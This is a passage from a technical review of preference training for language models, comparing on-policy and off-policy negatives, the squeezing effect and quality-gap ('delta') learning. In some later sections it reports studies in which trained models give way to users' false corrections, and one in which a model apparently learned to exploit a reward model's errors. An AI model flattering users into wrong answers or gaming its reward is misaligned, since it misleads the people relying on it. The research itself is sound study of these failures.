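$$\Delta z_r = -\eta\,(1 - p_r), \qquad \Delta z_i = +\eta\, p_i \ \text{ for every other answer } i$$

Every other answer's logit rises in proportion to its current probability. A step of size 1 against Auckland multiplies Sydney's probability by $e^{0.70}$, or 2.01, Canberra's by 1.22 and Melbourne's by 1.10. The results add up to 1.76, so the softmax divides each by 1.76. Only Sydney's multiplier is larger than that, so only Sydney's probability rises.

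| Answer | Before | After a step against Auckland | After a step against Sydney |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| Canberra | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Melbourne | 0.099 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| Auckland | 0.001 | 0.0002 | 0.001 |

The step against Auckland made that answer about a fifth as likely as before, as intended. But the model almost never said Auckland, and its rate of right answers fell from 20% to 14%. A step against Sydney, its usual mistake, makes all three other answers more likely, including the right one.

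Not all of the model's own mistakes work this well as negatives. A step against Melbourne, which the model outputs one time in ten, also lowers the probability of Canberra to 0.14. On-policy sampling helps because it produces common mistakes more often than rare ones. Seven out of eight wrong answers sampled from this model would be Sydney.

The example also leaves out DPO's upward push on the chosen response. If the two responses differ only in their last word, the side effects of the two pushes cancel. A step of size 1 for Canberra and against Auckland raises Canberra's logit by 1, lowers Auckland's by 1 and leaves the other two unchanged, so Canberra's probability doubles to 0.40. The side effects no longer cancel once the responses diverge, because each later word then follows different text. Responses from different sources often diverge within the first few words, so these pairs are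 probably more exposed to the side effect than pairs in which the rejected response is a copy with one fact altered.

### The squeezing effect during training

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, named this the squeezing effect. In a single softmax, the rejected answer always loses probability and the most likely of the other answers always gains it. Among the remaining answers, likely ones usually gain and unlikely ones usually lose. The losses tend to be worse when the rejected answer was already improbable or when the model strongly favours one answer.

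They use the effect to explain why all the responses they tracked during DPO training became less likely, including variants of the chosen one. They found that the lost probability went to whatever the model was already most likely to produce. If that is a common phrase, the model may start repeating it. However, unlikely negatives can't be the only cause of repetition, because MiniGPT-4 collapsed into repeated words when Zhao and colleagues trained it against its own image descriptions.

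DPO pushes less on pairs with a large margin, but this doesn't prevent the problem at the start of training, when every pair has a margin of zero, however unlikely its rejected response. DPO therefore pushes against Auckland as hard as it would against a common mistake.

"Likelihood displacement" means that the chosen response becomes less likely even though the margin grows. Squeezing also describes where the lost probability goes, but *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) treats the two as the same thing and traces both to the updates against rejected responses. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that handle images and text, finds squeezing when the rejected response is an "easy negative". The loss on such a pair is already small, but the gradient from the rejected response can remain large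 and noisy.

Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, measured these changes in Pythia-410M, a small model they trained on Anthropic's HH dataset of human preferences. With ordinary DPO, the log-probability of rejected responses fell by 26.4, that of chosen responses by 11.9, and that of unrelated responses by 27.6, while that of the model's most likely output rose by 5.9. The margin between chosen and rejected responses still grew by 14.5, so a developer watching only the margin would have thought training was going well.

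Their remedy keeps the outside responses but weakens the push against those that are already improbable. It multiplies the rejected response's term in the DPO loss by a gate

$$g = \sigma\big(50\,(s - 0.10)\big)$$

where $s$ is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the target model gives to the tokens in the rejected response. At $s = 0.20$ the gate is 0.99 and training is almost ordinary DPO. At 0.10 it is 0.5, and near zero it is less than 0.01. With this gate, the margin grew by only 8.5, but the chosen responses gained 1.2 instead of losing 11.9, and unrelated responses lost only 1.4.

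That supports the idea that much of the damage comes from pushing down responses that are already improbable. It also somewhat weakens the case for on-policy negatives, because a developer could gate other models' answers instead of replacing them. But the size of the problem varies greatly. On the same dataset, ordinary DPO lowered the log-probability of the chosen responses by 6.2 for Qwen1.5-7B and by only 0.06 for LLaMA-7B. There is also little evidence that the gate improves what models write. Mouiche and Bahi had judges compare outputs on only 30 prompts, and the gated models won 52% to 69% of the comparisons.

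### The on-policy recipe

To train a model on its own mistakes, a developer can proceed as follows:

1. Have the target model write several answers to each prompt, with enough randomness that the answers differ.
2. Score every answer. In mathematics and coding, a verifier can check the result or run the code. For other prompts, developers use a reward model or a language model as judge.
3. Pair a high-scoring answer with a low-scoring one to the same prompt, and drop prompts where all the answers are good or all are bad.
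4. Train the target model on the pairs.
5. Sample new answers from the updated model and repeat.

*CROCO* (Zhang, Basirat and Elliott, 2026) followed the first four steps to improve models in seven European languages. (*From Lists to Emojis* is by a different group.) EuroLLM-9B generated 64 answers to each of 20,000 prompts per language, and a reward model scored them. The highest-scoring answer became the chosen response.

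**How low the rejected answer should score.** For the rejected answer, Zhang and colleagues took the one scoring closest to two standard deviations below the prompt's average, rather than the lowest-scoring one. If the average is 10 and the standard deviation is 3, they look for an answer that scores about 4. They borrowed this rule from earlier English-language research, which found that such answers worked better than the worst ones. If scores follow a bell curve, the two choices are close in rank, since only one or two of the 64 answers will score below that point. The rule also needs many samples. With four answers, none can score two standard deviations below the average, so the rule picks the lowest. The earlier finding fits with *AIR*, where very large quality gaps worked less well than moderate ones. One possible reason is that the worst answer is often a failure, such as garbled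 text, that the model would rarely repeat.

In theory, sampled answers become outdated during training, because an answer that was likely at the start may become improbable after enough training against it. Tajwar and colleagues tested this by varying how many answers they collected before each round of updates. The more they collected, the more the model had changed by the time it trained on the last ones. Fresher samples led to faster learning and better results when the reward favoured very short answers, which the starting model rarely wrote, but made hardly any difference when the reward favoured answers of average length.

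These experiments give only limited support to the broader claim that negatives should come from the target model. The stale samples came from a slightly earlier stage of that model, so the experiments test mild policy mismatch and don't test source mismatch. Tajwar and colleagues also found that, even on a fixed dataset, models learn faster with methods that lower the probability of rejected responses than with methods that only imitate good ones, so the squeezing effect is not a reason to give up negatives altogether.

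In *CROCO*, training on a fixed set of EuroLLM's own answers raised scores on Danish tasks by about 0.6 points, while sampling new answers throughout training left them within 0.2 points of where they started. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the model learned to exploit the reward model's errors when answers were resampled, which is harder to do with a fixed dataset. They consider the result only suggestive because they tested one language and were limited to 16 answers per prompt instead of 64.

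Sampling new responses also doesn't make every update safe. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends Ren and Sutherland's analysis to GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples new responses at every iteration. It proposes a score for identifying tokens that would do harm if the model trained on them.

### What the recipe costs and where it fails

The main drawback is the amount of computation, which must be repeated for every new target model. *CROCO* needed 1.28 million answers per language, all scored by a reward model with 8 billion parameters. Using each sample more than once saves some of this computation. In one of the experiments by Tajwar and colleagues, two updates per sample worked better than one, but too much reuse made the results worse.

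The recipe also depends on a reliable scorer. The reward model in *CROCO* picks the better of two responses 88% of the time on a multilingual test, but two answers from the same model may be harder to tell apart than the test pairs. Choosing answers with very different scores reduces the number of wrong labels. In some fields, even people disagree about what counts as better. Chen, Shen and Tang (2026), in *Rolling With Resistance*, asked three people with counselling training to rate how well a counsellor's reply kept a client focused on a goal. The raters' average agreement was 0.13, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

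A model may also make too few mistakes to fill a dataset. In the same study, Qwen2.5-7B gave in to a reluctant client in about 3% of its replies, so it supplied only 20 pairs for training against this failure, while Llama-3.1-8B supplied 47.

Finally, the scorer can bring back a style shortcut that on-policy sampling was supposed to remove. Suppose a reward model gives long answers higher scores. The target model writes both responses, so authorship doesn't distinguish them, but the chosen response will usually be longer. Training then teaches the model to write longer answers. Chen and colleagues, who note that language-model judges favour wordy answers, kept the lengths of the two responses within 15% of each other. Matching lengths doesn't correct a scorer's other biases, such as those towards lists or a confident tone.

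### Training against errors the model rarely makes

The counselling study comes closest to testing whether a model learns from errors it doesn't make. Chen and colleagues wanted models to respond well when a client argues against change, for example by saying that heavy drinking is normal for students. A counsellor can fail by giving in or by lecturing the client. At first, a strong model played a bad counsellor and wrote rejected replies of both kinds. After DPO, the target model ranked the chosen reply higher in nearly 80% of training pairs. But its own replies hardly changed, and a judge preferred them to the original model's about half the time.

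The target model's behaviour changed only after Chen and colleagues added its own bad replies. They conclude that the scripted replies had only taught the model to avoid what it already avoided. However, they also changed the training settings, so either the new replies or the new settings could explain the difference. The first attempt used a single pass over the data, while the later runs used three passes at twice the learning rate. In their appendix, they themselves attribute the first attempt's failure to too small an update.

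A second comparison kept the settings fixed. Of Qwen3-8B's sampled replies, 35% lectured and 8.5% gave in. Training on 527 pairs to reduce lecturing gave the model a 61% win rate against the original for respecting the client's autonomy. Training on 499 pairs to reduce giving in had no significant effect. This fits the argument that correcting a rare error achieves little, but the comparison is between two kinds of error, not two sources of negatives.

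A model's own mistakes can also contain behavior that a developer wants to keep. After training against lecturing, the model's win rate for keeping the client focused on the goal fell to 40%. The lecturing replies were pushy, but they kept the conversation on the goal, so the model learned to do less of both.

These results mainly concern policy mismatch. Adding the target model's bad replies made the rejected set more like that model's own writing, but the chosen and rejected replies still came from different sources, because the chosen ones included real therapists' words and scripted examples.

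### Both answers from another model

A clean test of policy mismatch would take both responses from one outside model, so that authorship can't reveal the label. In *CROCO*, Zhang and colleagues ran such a test by training EuroLLM-9B on pairs written entirely by the smaller aya-3B. They used the same reward model and selection rule as for pairs of EuroLLM's own answers. With aya-3B's answers, average scores rose by at most 1.7 points in any language and often stayed flat or fell slightly. With EuroLLM's own answers, the largest gain was 3.6 points.

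They describe this as a sharp contrast, but most of the on-policy gains were small too. When they trained on all seven languages together, the average gain was 0.4 points with EuroLLM's own answers and 0.2 with aya's. For Danish, aya's answers gave the larger gain, 1.7 points against 1.1.

Even this small difference may not come from policy mismatch. Aya has a third as many parameters, so its best answers may have been worse. Zhang and colleagues also sampled Aya's answers at a temperature of 0.1 instead of 0.7, so its 64 answers to a prompt were probably more alike, which would leave less difference between the chosen and rejected responses. The test therefore provides little evidence that policy mismatch alone does much harm.

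### Four combinations of sources

An early and often repeated experiment varies the sources of the chosen and rejected responses separately. *3D-Properties* (Yan, Miao and colleagues, 2024) did this for mathematics with two Baichuan2 models. The 33-billion-parameter model wrote eight solutions to each problem, and GPT-4 picked the best and worst as the on-policy chosen and rejected responses. The off-policy chosen responses were the dataset's own solutions, and the rejected ones came from Qwen1.5-7B, a weaker model.

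GPT-4 then graded the trained models on 3,072 test problems. The table gives the share of solutions with full marks for both the answer and the working:

| Chosen response | Rejected response | Baichuan2-13B | Baichuan2-33B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before preference training) | None | 20.1% | 44.5% |
| Baichuan2-33B | Baichuan2-33B | 23.6% | 47.5% |
| Dataset's solution | Baichuan2-33B | 19.8% | 44.2% |
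| Baichuan2-33B | Qwen1.5-7B | 17.2% | 44.5% |
| Dataset's solution | Qwen1.5-7B | 15.9% | 46.6% |

(The published averages for the 13B model give each of the two test sets the other's weight. Correcting this lowers the figures but leaves the four kinds of pair in the same order.)

Both models did best when the chosen and rejected responses were both on-policy. That was also the only arrangement in which one model wrote both responses, so the experiment can't show whether source mismatch or policy mismatch lowered scores in the other three.

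The results for the 33B model point towards source mismatch. Pairs with two outside responses scored within a point of the on-policy pairs and beat both kinds of pair that mixed an outside response with one of the model's own. The 33B model assigned similarly low probabilities to the two outside responses, but in the mixed pairs it assigned one response a much higher probability than the other. The difference between the two responses seems to have mattered, rather than their distance from the model's own writing. But a two-point gap is only modestly larger than chance would produce with this many problems.

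The 13B model did worst with two outside responses, which fits the policy-mismatch explanation better. But none of its pairs were truly on-policy, because Yan and colleagues reused the 33B model's solutions when the smaller model produced too few good ones. They argued that the two models produce similar text, but their measurements cast doubt on that. The 33B model assigned the tokens in those solutions a typical probability of about 0.70, compared with about 0.40 for the 13B model. The 13B model's 3.5-point gain therefore came from the answers of a different, though closely related, model.

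Yan and colleagues explain their results with a calculation similar to the softmax example. In the DPO loss, the gradients for the probabilities of the rejected and chosen responses have sizes in the ratio

$$\frac{\pi_\theta(c)}{\pi_\theta(r)}$$

If the rejected response is 200 times less likely than the chosen one, the gradient with respect to its probability is 200 times larger. The paper argues that DPO then mainly suppresses the rejected response and loses the ability to improve the chosen one. In a toy model with ten possible responses, the best response reached a probability of about 0.6 when all the responses in the pairs started out fairly likely. However, training adjusts logits rather than probabilities, and the paper's appendix shows that the gradients for individual logits stay at a similar scale.

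They also found likelihood displacement only with the fully on-policy pairs, which worked best. After training on those pairs, both models assigned the chosen responses slightly lower probability than before, whereas in the other three arrangements that probability rose. The probability of the rejected responses fell least with the fully on-policy pairs, as Yan and colleagues predicted, so a steep fall for the rejected response may be a better warning sign than a small fall for the chosen one.

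### Where on-policy answers help

The benefit may depend on the task. *SIMPLEMIX* (Li and Khashabi, 2025) trained two 8-billion-parameter models on prompts from UltraFeedback. The off-policy pairs used two responses from the dataset's pool of models. For the on-policy pairs, the target model wrote several responses, and a reward model picked the best and worst. The paper compared the trained models' answers with GPT-4 Turbo's on AlpacaEval 2.0, using win rates that correct for length.

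For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on-policy training did better by 5.7 percentage points on mathematics prompts and 7.0 on coding prompts, while off-policy training did better by 2.9 points on creative writing and 3.3 on personal recommendations. The pattern wasn't due to on-policy training doing better on longer answers. Li and Khashabi conclude that a model's own answers help mainly where an answer is objectively right or wrong.

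One possible explanation is that a mathematical mistake is specific to the model that makes it, so the model benefits from seeing its own. In creative writing there may be no error to correct, and answers from a pool of models offer ideas that the target model wouldn't have produced. But the evidence is thin, because AlpacaEval has only 805 prompts, so each category is small, and a language model judges the mathematics by preference instead of checking the results.

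Like *3D-Properties*, this comparison changes both kinds of mismatch. But in pairs from UltraFeedback's pool, a response's source only partly predicts its label, and with this weaker cue the overall difference between on-policy and off-policy training almost disappeared. Their win rates were 27.3% and 27.9% for Llama, and 15.2% and 14.2% for the other model, Tulu 3.

By contrast, *More is Less* found a large advantage for self-generated pairs over pairs whose source completely determined the label. Together, these results suggest that much of the apparent benefit of on-policy negatives comes from removing the source as a cue to the label, at least outside mathematics and coding.

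Li and Khashabi got their best results by mixing on-policy and off-policy data equally. With the same number of pairs, the win rate rose to 29.4% for Llama and 20.6% for Tulu 3. As in *AIR*, outside answers added something the target model's own samples lacked. Some studies also find that off-policy pairs can work better than on-policy ones.

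## The view that other models' answers work if the quality gap is right

A third group of researchers argues that other models can write both responses, even models weaker than the one being trained, as long as the chosen response is sufficiently better than the rejected one. Most of the evidence comes from *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison et al., 2025), where "delta" means the difference in quality between the two responses.

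Their hypothesis is that some naturally occurring preference pairs meet two conditions:

1. The chosen response is no better than what the target model can already write, so training the model to imitate it would do harm or at best no good.
2. Preference training on the pair still makes the model better than the chosen response.

Geng and colleagues claim only that some pairs with a positive quality gap help, and they found others that did harm.

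### Weak answers that improved a stronger model

Geng and colleagues removed every UltraFeedback response from a model rated close to or above Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard. They used the remaining pairs, which they called UltraFeedback-Weak, to train the stronger Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate the chosen responses, lowered the model's average on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1. DPO on the same chosen responses, paired with worse ones, raised it to 64.5.

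In a second experiment, the target model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, wrote the chosen responses to 50,000 prompts, so they were only as good as its own output. The smaller Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote the rejected responses. Training the 8B model to imitate its own answers lowered its average score from 63.9 to 62.7, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 64.3. When Geng and colleagues reversed the pairs, so that training favoured the smaller model's answers, the average fell to 63.2. The direction of the quality gap therefore seems to matter, but these differences are small.

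The largest gains came from a simplified version of Tülu 3, an open recipe for training chatbots. In the original recipe, strong models, some with 70 billion parameters or more, answered 271,000 prompts and GPT-4o scored the answers, all for about $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts and the starting model, Tülu-3-8B-SFT, but used no judge. One small model wrote every chosen response, and an even smaller one from the same family wrote every rejected response.

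| Preference data | Chosen generator's GSM8K score | Target's GSM8K score | Target's AlpacaEval 2 score | Target's average on 11 benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 76.0 | 12.2 | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 66.2 | 79.8 | 15.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 75.7 | 81.5 | 24.9 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 77.7 | 83.4 | 36.1 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 pairs | Many generators | 84.2 | 32.8 | 63.0 |

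The best small-model pairs, from Qwen 3B, performed as well as the original Tülu 3 pairs. The two sets tie at an average of 66.1 even without AlpacaEval. That benchmark accounts for about a third of the 6-point gain, and style could have influenced its judge.

The target model may have improved partly by learning from a model that is better at math. Qwen 2.5 3B has about the same overall average as the target, Tülu-3-8B-SFT, but it scores 63.1 on MATH, a set of competition problems. The target started at 31.2 on MATH and reached 42.6. The pairs with chosen responses from Qwen 1.5B are a cleaner test, because that model scored 10 points below the target on GSM8K and the target still improved by almost 4 points.

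### How a model can overtake both generators

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, derived a formula that helps explain this, although they are sceptical about the importance of the gap. Suppose the chosen responses come from a distribution $\pi_c$ and the rejected ones come independently from $\pi_r$. The model that minimises the DPO loss is then

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(a) \propto \left(\frac{\pi_c(a)}{\pi_r(a)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\text{ref}}(a)$$

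Training multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by a factor that depends on how much more often the answer appears among the chosen responses than among the rejected ones.

Suppose a larger generator names Canberra as Australia's capital 60% of the time and Sydney 40%, while a smaller one does the reverse. The target model already answers Canberra 80% of the time, so imitating the larger generator would lower that towards 60%. But Canberra is 1.5 times as common among the chosen responses as among the rejected ones, and Sydney only two-thirds as common, so DPO multiplies the odds of Canberra by $2.25^{1/\beta}$. With $\beta$ at 1, the odds rise from 4 to 9, which is a probability of 90%. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the probability exceeds 99.9%. These figures assume unlimited training on unlimited data, and real training stops well before reaching them.

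The same calculation applies to style. If the larger generator opened 60% of its answers with "Great question!" and the smaller one 40%, the odds of that opening would grow by the same factor.

Geng and colleagues proved a related result for a simple linear classifier, which they call the student. It learns from two teachers, favouring the better one's labels over the worse one's. Each classifier is a direction in a space with many dimensions, and its accuracy depends on the angle between that direction and the correct one. Training moves the student along the difference between the two teachers' directions. This improves the student, at least at first, if

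$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) > \alpha_0 \,\langle e_0, e_\Delta \rangle$$

Here $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ are the cosines of the angles that the student, the better teacher and the worse teacher make with the correct direction. The vector $e_0$ is the part of the student's direction perpendicular to the correct one, which represents the student's errors. The vector $e_\Delta$ is the perpendicular part of the difference between the teachers. The left side is the useful signal. The right side is large when the difference between the teachers points the same way as the student's errors, so that training would reinforce them.

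If the student is 80% accurate and the teachers are 70% and 60% accurate, the cosines are 0.81, 0.59 and 0.31, and the left side is about 0.096. Geng and colleagues show that with more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of randomly drawn teacher pairs with these accuracies would improve the student, because random errors in so many dimensions are almost unrelated.

Real language models are not randomly drawn, because they learn from overlapping data and share tendencies such as wordiness. In this example, if the teachers' errors are unrelated to each other, a cosine of only about 0.16 between $e_0$ and $e_\Delta$ would cancel the useful signal. The proof therefore shows that a student can learn from two weaker teachers, but not how often consistent differences in style interfere with this.

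### A gap in style alone

Geng and colleagues also tested a purely stylistic gap. They defined quality as the number of bold section headings in a response and trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which normally averaged 5.9 per response.

| Training | Headings in chosen response | Headings in rejected response | Headings the model wrote afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 5.9 |
| Supervised | 9 | – | 24.6 |
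| Supervised | 3 | – | 4.4 |
| Supervised | 2 | – | 2.9 |
| DPO | 3 | 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO | 2 | 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO | 3 | 3 | 6.1 |

Training the model to imitate responses with three headings made it write fewer headings than before, as expected. But training it to prefer responses with three headings over responses with two made it write an average of 81.1, turning almost every word into a heading. Reversing the preference nearly eliminated headings, and training on pairs with equal numbers of headings had almost no effect.

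The result meets both conditions of the hypothesis. It also supports the worry about style, because a difference of one heading per pair changed the model's writing far beyond anything in the data.

### How big the gap should be

Geng and colleagues tested how much the size of the quality gap matters by making 21 datasets, one for each pair of seven Qwen 2.5 models ranging from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The larger model in each pair wrote the chosen responses. GPT-4o rated a sample of each model's answers from 1 to 5. After training, Tülu-3-8B-SFT's average score rose as the rating gap widened to about 0.55 points, then levelled off.

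The chosen responses also had to be roughly as good as the target model's own. Pairs with chosen responses from Qwen 1.5B helped less than their quality gap predicted. Chosen responses better than the target model's own added little further benefit. DPO with Qwen 3B's answers as the chosen responses gained more than supervised fine-tuning on Qwen 72B's answers.

Two datasets that paired chosen responses from the 72B model with rejected ones from the 32B or 14B model lowered the score. Both the chosen and rejected responses became less likely during training. Geng and colleagues suspect that training made good behaviour less likely, because even the rejected responses were much better than the target model's own. A positive gap is therefore not enough if the rejected response is something the target model should learn to write.

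### The argument that the chosen response matters most

Pan and colleagues agree that the two responses must differ, but argue that the quality of the chosen one largely determines the result. They took five responses to each prompt, ranked them with a reward model, and trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT on different pairs of chosen and rejected responses. The starting model scored 12.7 on AlpacaEval. When they used UltraFeedback prompts and always chose the best response, the model scored between 33.6 and 36.5 after training, whichever of the others they rejected. When they always rejected the worst response, the score rose from 25.8 to 36.5 as the chosen response improved.

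Improving the chosen response while keeping the rejected one fixed also widens the gap, so Pan and colleagues tried to measure the two effects separately. In datasets with similar gaps, better chosen responses added 7 to 9 points on AlpacaEval. When the chosen responses were identical, widening the gap added only 0.8 to 1.4 points.

They also analysed what happens when the chosen responses stay fixed and the rejected ones are fresh samples from the target model throughout training. The pushes against such samples almost cancel on average, because

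$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a) = \nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a) = 0$$

The probabilities always add up to one, so the last gradient is zero. When $\beta$ is small, the rest is approximately supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses, with a penalty for drifting from the reference model. In an experiment with UltraFeedback prompts, this version of DPO scored 37.6 on AlpacaEval and 79.7 on GSM8K, compared with 35.8 and 79.5 for supervised fine-tuning.

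This result also implies that an on-policy negative, a sample from the target model, adds information only if a judge or verifier selects it for being worse than the model's usual answers. The pushes cancel only if the samples are fresh. If the developer samples once and trains on that fixed set, the pushes stop cancelling as the model changes, which may help explain why training against a model's own answers has sometimes gone badly.

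Pan and colleagues' stronger claim, that the chosen responses effectively cap performance, doesn't follow from their formula in general. They point out that DPO reproduces the distribution of the chosen responses if the rejected responses come from the reference model and $\beta$ is 1. But at the usual $\beta$ of 0.1, the formula goes well beyond that distribution. They also prove, in an idealised setting, that DPO can't make a good response more likely if it never appears in the data. Real models, however, generalise between responses, as Geng and colleagues' model did when it wrote 81 headings after seeing at most three.

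The two groups' experiments conflict less than their conclusions do. Both found that worse rejected responses add little once the gap is large enough. Much of Pan and colleagues' case for better chosen responses rests on AlpacaEval. But on GSM8K, the target model's score rose from 76.8 to 79.3 when it was trained to prefer the second-worst response to the worst, and to 80.4 when the best response was the chosen one. Most of the gain in mathematics therefore didn't require a good chosen response.

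### The stage of training

Some of the disagreement about sources may come from testing models at different stages of training. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) found that whether on-policy or off-policy data works better depends on the stage.

The delta learning results also vary with the starting model. Tülu-3-8B-SFT, which had received supervised fine-tuning but no preference training, gained between 2 and 6 points from small-model pairs. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained on preferences, gained less than 1 point from UltraFeedback-Weak or its own answers. The pairs and benchmarks also differed, so the stage of training is only one possible explanation.

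Mixing sources can also help within a single round of training. Pan and colleagues added a small share of on-policy rejected responses to their off-policy data. With good chosen responses, a 10% share raised the AlpacaEval score from 34.5 to 39.4, but with poor ones it raised the score only from 25.8 to 27.7. A 20% share did no better. On-policy responses therefore seem to help more when the off-policy data is already good.

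### How Olmo 3 uses the gap

*Olmo 3* (2025) describes how a large open project used delta learning. For Olmo 3 Think, which writes out long reasoning before it answers, Qwen3 32B wrote the chosen responses and Qwen3 0.6B wrote the rejected ones, each including the model's own reasoning. Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses lowered a 7B development model's average score from 70.3 to 64.5, while DPO on the pairs instead raised it to 72.9.

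Qwen3 32B scored 83.2 on those benchmarks, so the target model was not learning from a weaker teacher. The Olmo team suspects that imitation failed because the target model had already learned from better answers. The experiment therefore supports the claim that training on preference pairs can help when imitation hurts, but it doesn't test whether the trained model can outperform both models that generated the answers.

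For Olmo 3 Instruct, which answers without long reasoning, the team used the same two Qwen models with reasoning turned off to make about half of the 260,000 pairs. Most of the others came from a pool of models, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. The team's first attempt at these judged pairs updated the recipe for the previous Olmo with better generators and a better judge. On average, it worked no better than the old data:

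| Preference data | MATH | BIG-Bench Hard | AlpacaEval 2 | Average of nine benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (development model) | 65.5 | 47.7 | 23.8 | 51.9 |
| Old Olmo 2 pairs | 71.3 | 55.6 | 35.2 | 55.5 |
| Better generators and judge | 72.2 | 51.2 | 47.5 | 55.4 |
| The same, with weak generators always included | 71.6 | 50.4 | 44.4 | 56.3 |
| The same, with the lowest-scoring answer rejected | 72.6 | 53.6 | 47.0 | 57.4 |
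| Qwen3 32B over 0.6B | 79.1 | 49.5 | 46.1 | 57.6 |
| Judged pairs and Qwen pairs together | 80.0 | 66.9 | 49.8 | 60.4 |

The team attributes this result to the small quality gap between the chosen and rejected responses, since nearly all the new generators were good. Deliberately making the rejected responses worse raised the average by 2 points. The better generators raised the AlpacaEval score by 12 points over the old data, but scores on several other benchmarks fell, so a developer who looked only at AlpacaEval would have considered the update a success.

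The Qwen pairs helped more with mathematics, while the judged pairs helped more with following precise instructions. Combining them raised the average score by almost 3 points over the Qwen pairs alone. About two-thirds of that increase came from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, so the benefit is less general than the average suggests.

Both kinds of pair taught the model to write longer answers, since larger models tend to write more and judges favour longer responses. The chosen response was at least 564 tokens longer than the rejected one in a fifth of the Qwen pairs, and at least 538 tokens longer in a fifth of the judged pairs. The team therefore kept only chat and multi-turn pairs whose responses differed in length by at most 100 tokens.

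The length filter made the model's answers shorter and lowered its scores on some mathematics benchmarks. But after reinforcement learning, the model did better than one trained without the filter. The team suggests that shorter answers made better use of the limited space for each response during that stage.

### Whether the gains could come from style

Geng and colleagues' best reply to the style objection is that their models improved on benchmarks with checkable answers. A model that had learned only to sound like Qwen 3B wouldn't solve more school mathematics problems. But style can affect these scores too, because a model that writes out more steps may make fewer mistakes. Olmo 3's mathematics scores dropped under length control, which suggests that some of the gains from preference training came with longer answers.

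The reversed pairs show that the gains depend on which response DPO favours, but they don't rule out that the model learned only style. Reversing a pair also reverses its style difference, so a model that had learned only style would also change in the opposite direction, as the one trained on bold headings did.

Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, found that Olmo 3's pairs pass on an unwanted trait in the same way. They asked models factual questions, objected to the correct answers, and counted how often the models switched to wrong ones. DPO raised the rate for Olmo 3 7B from 12% to 32%. Training on the Qwen pairs alone gave 35%, and reversing those pairs gave 0.6%.

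Hardly any pairs show a user objecting to an answer, and none of those show the model giving way to a false correction. A judge found that the chosen responses agreed with the user slightly less often than the rejected ones. Yet Qwen3 32B gives way 22.5 times as often as Qwen3 0.6B. Across 15 pairs of generators, the logarithm of the ratio between the two generators' rates explained 76% of the variation in how often the trained model gave way. Filtering out the 60,000 most suspicious examples didn't solve the problem. The pairs apparently carry many differences between their generators, including some that can't be seen in any single response.

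Generators from the same family share some style, which should weaken the shortcut, but large differences remain. In the datasets that Curci and colleagues made, Gemma 2 27B wrote a longer answer than Gemma 2 9B 87% of the time. Two Olmo 2 models wrote answers of similar length but formatted them differently. On mathematics problems, a classifier given only formatting features, such as bold text and answer markers, would rank a random chosen response above a random rejected one 83% of the time for the Olmo 2 pair and every time for another pair of generators.

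Curci and colleagues also found much smaller gains than Geng and colleagues did. They trained OLMo2-1B-SFT on pairs from five combinations of generators, each within one model family, and its average score fell by 0.14 points. Training on the original data, which used many generators and a judge, raised it by 4.80 points. The datasets differ in both their labels and their number of generators, so it is hard to isolate style as the cause.

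The target model seems to matter too. Pairs from Qwen3 32B and 0.6B raised this 1B model's average by only 0.67 points, while pairs from the same two generators raised the 7B development version of Olmo 3 Instruct by 5.7 points. The prompts and benchmarks differed, but a small target model may be less able to learn the difference in quality, or more likely to learn differences in style instead.

These results don't extend easily to generators from different families, whose styles may differ much more. UltraFeedback-Weak mixes families, but a judge labelled its pairs, so a response's source only partly predicted its label. The pairs with GPT-4o's answers in *More is Less*, which did so badly on safety, also mixed families, but their labels depended entirely on the source.

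## How to detect that a model is separating pairs by style

To show that a model separates pairs by style, a developer needs evidence that a stylistic feature predicts the label in the training data and that the trained model relies on that feature. The data alone can establish the first. To establish the second, the developer must alter or select responses so that style and quality no longer go together, then check which one the model follows.

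### Measuring how much the responses differ

The quickest check is to count how often the chosen response is longer than the rejected one. The share is about 50% when length isn't a cue, and it was 87% in the Gemma 2 pairs that Curci and colleagues made. Counting pairs is better than comparing average lengths because a few very long responses can raise an average without making length a useful cue in most pairs.

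Another simple measure is ROUGE-1, which scores the word overlap between two texts from 0 to 1. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) used it to check a benchmark that tests whether reward models can pick the answer that suits a particular user. Gemini 3 Flash wrote both responses in each pair and was told to cover the user's needs in one and avoid them in the other. The average overlap was about 0.40, which Ma and colleagues take as evidence that the two responses are close in style. But *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (Sun, Yin and colleagues, 2025) found an average of 0.50 between different chatbots' answers to the same prompt, and 0.66 between two answers from the same chatbot. The two papers used different prompts, so the comparison is rough, but 0.40 doesn't look especially high. Low overlap doesn't prove a difference in style either, since answers with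 different content also share fewer words.

Huang and Goyal's score for pair quality, the distance-calibrated reward margin (DCRM), compares the difference that a reward model values with the total difference between the responses:

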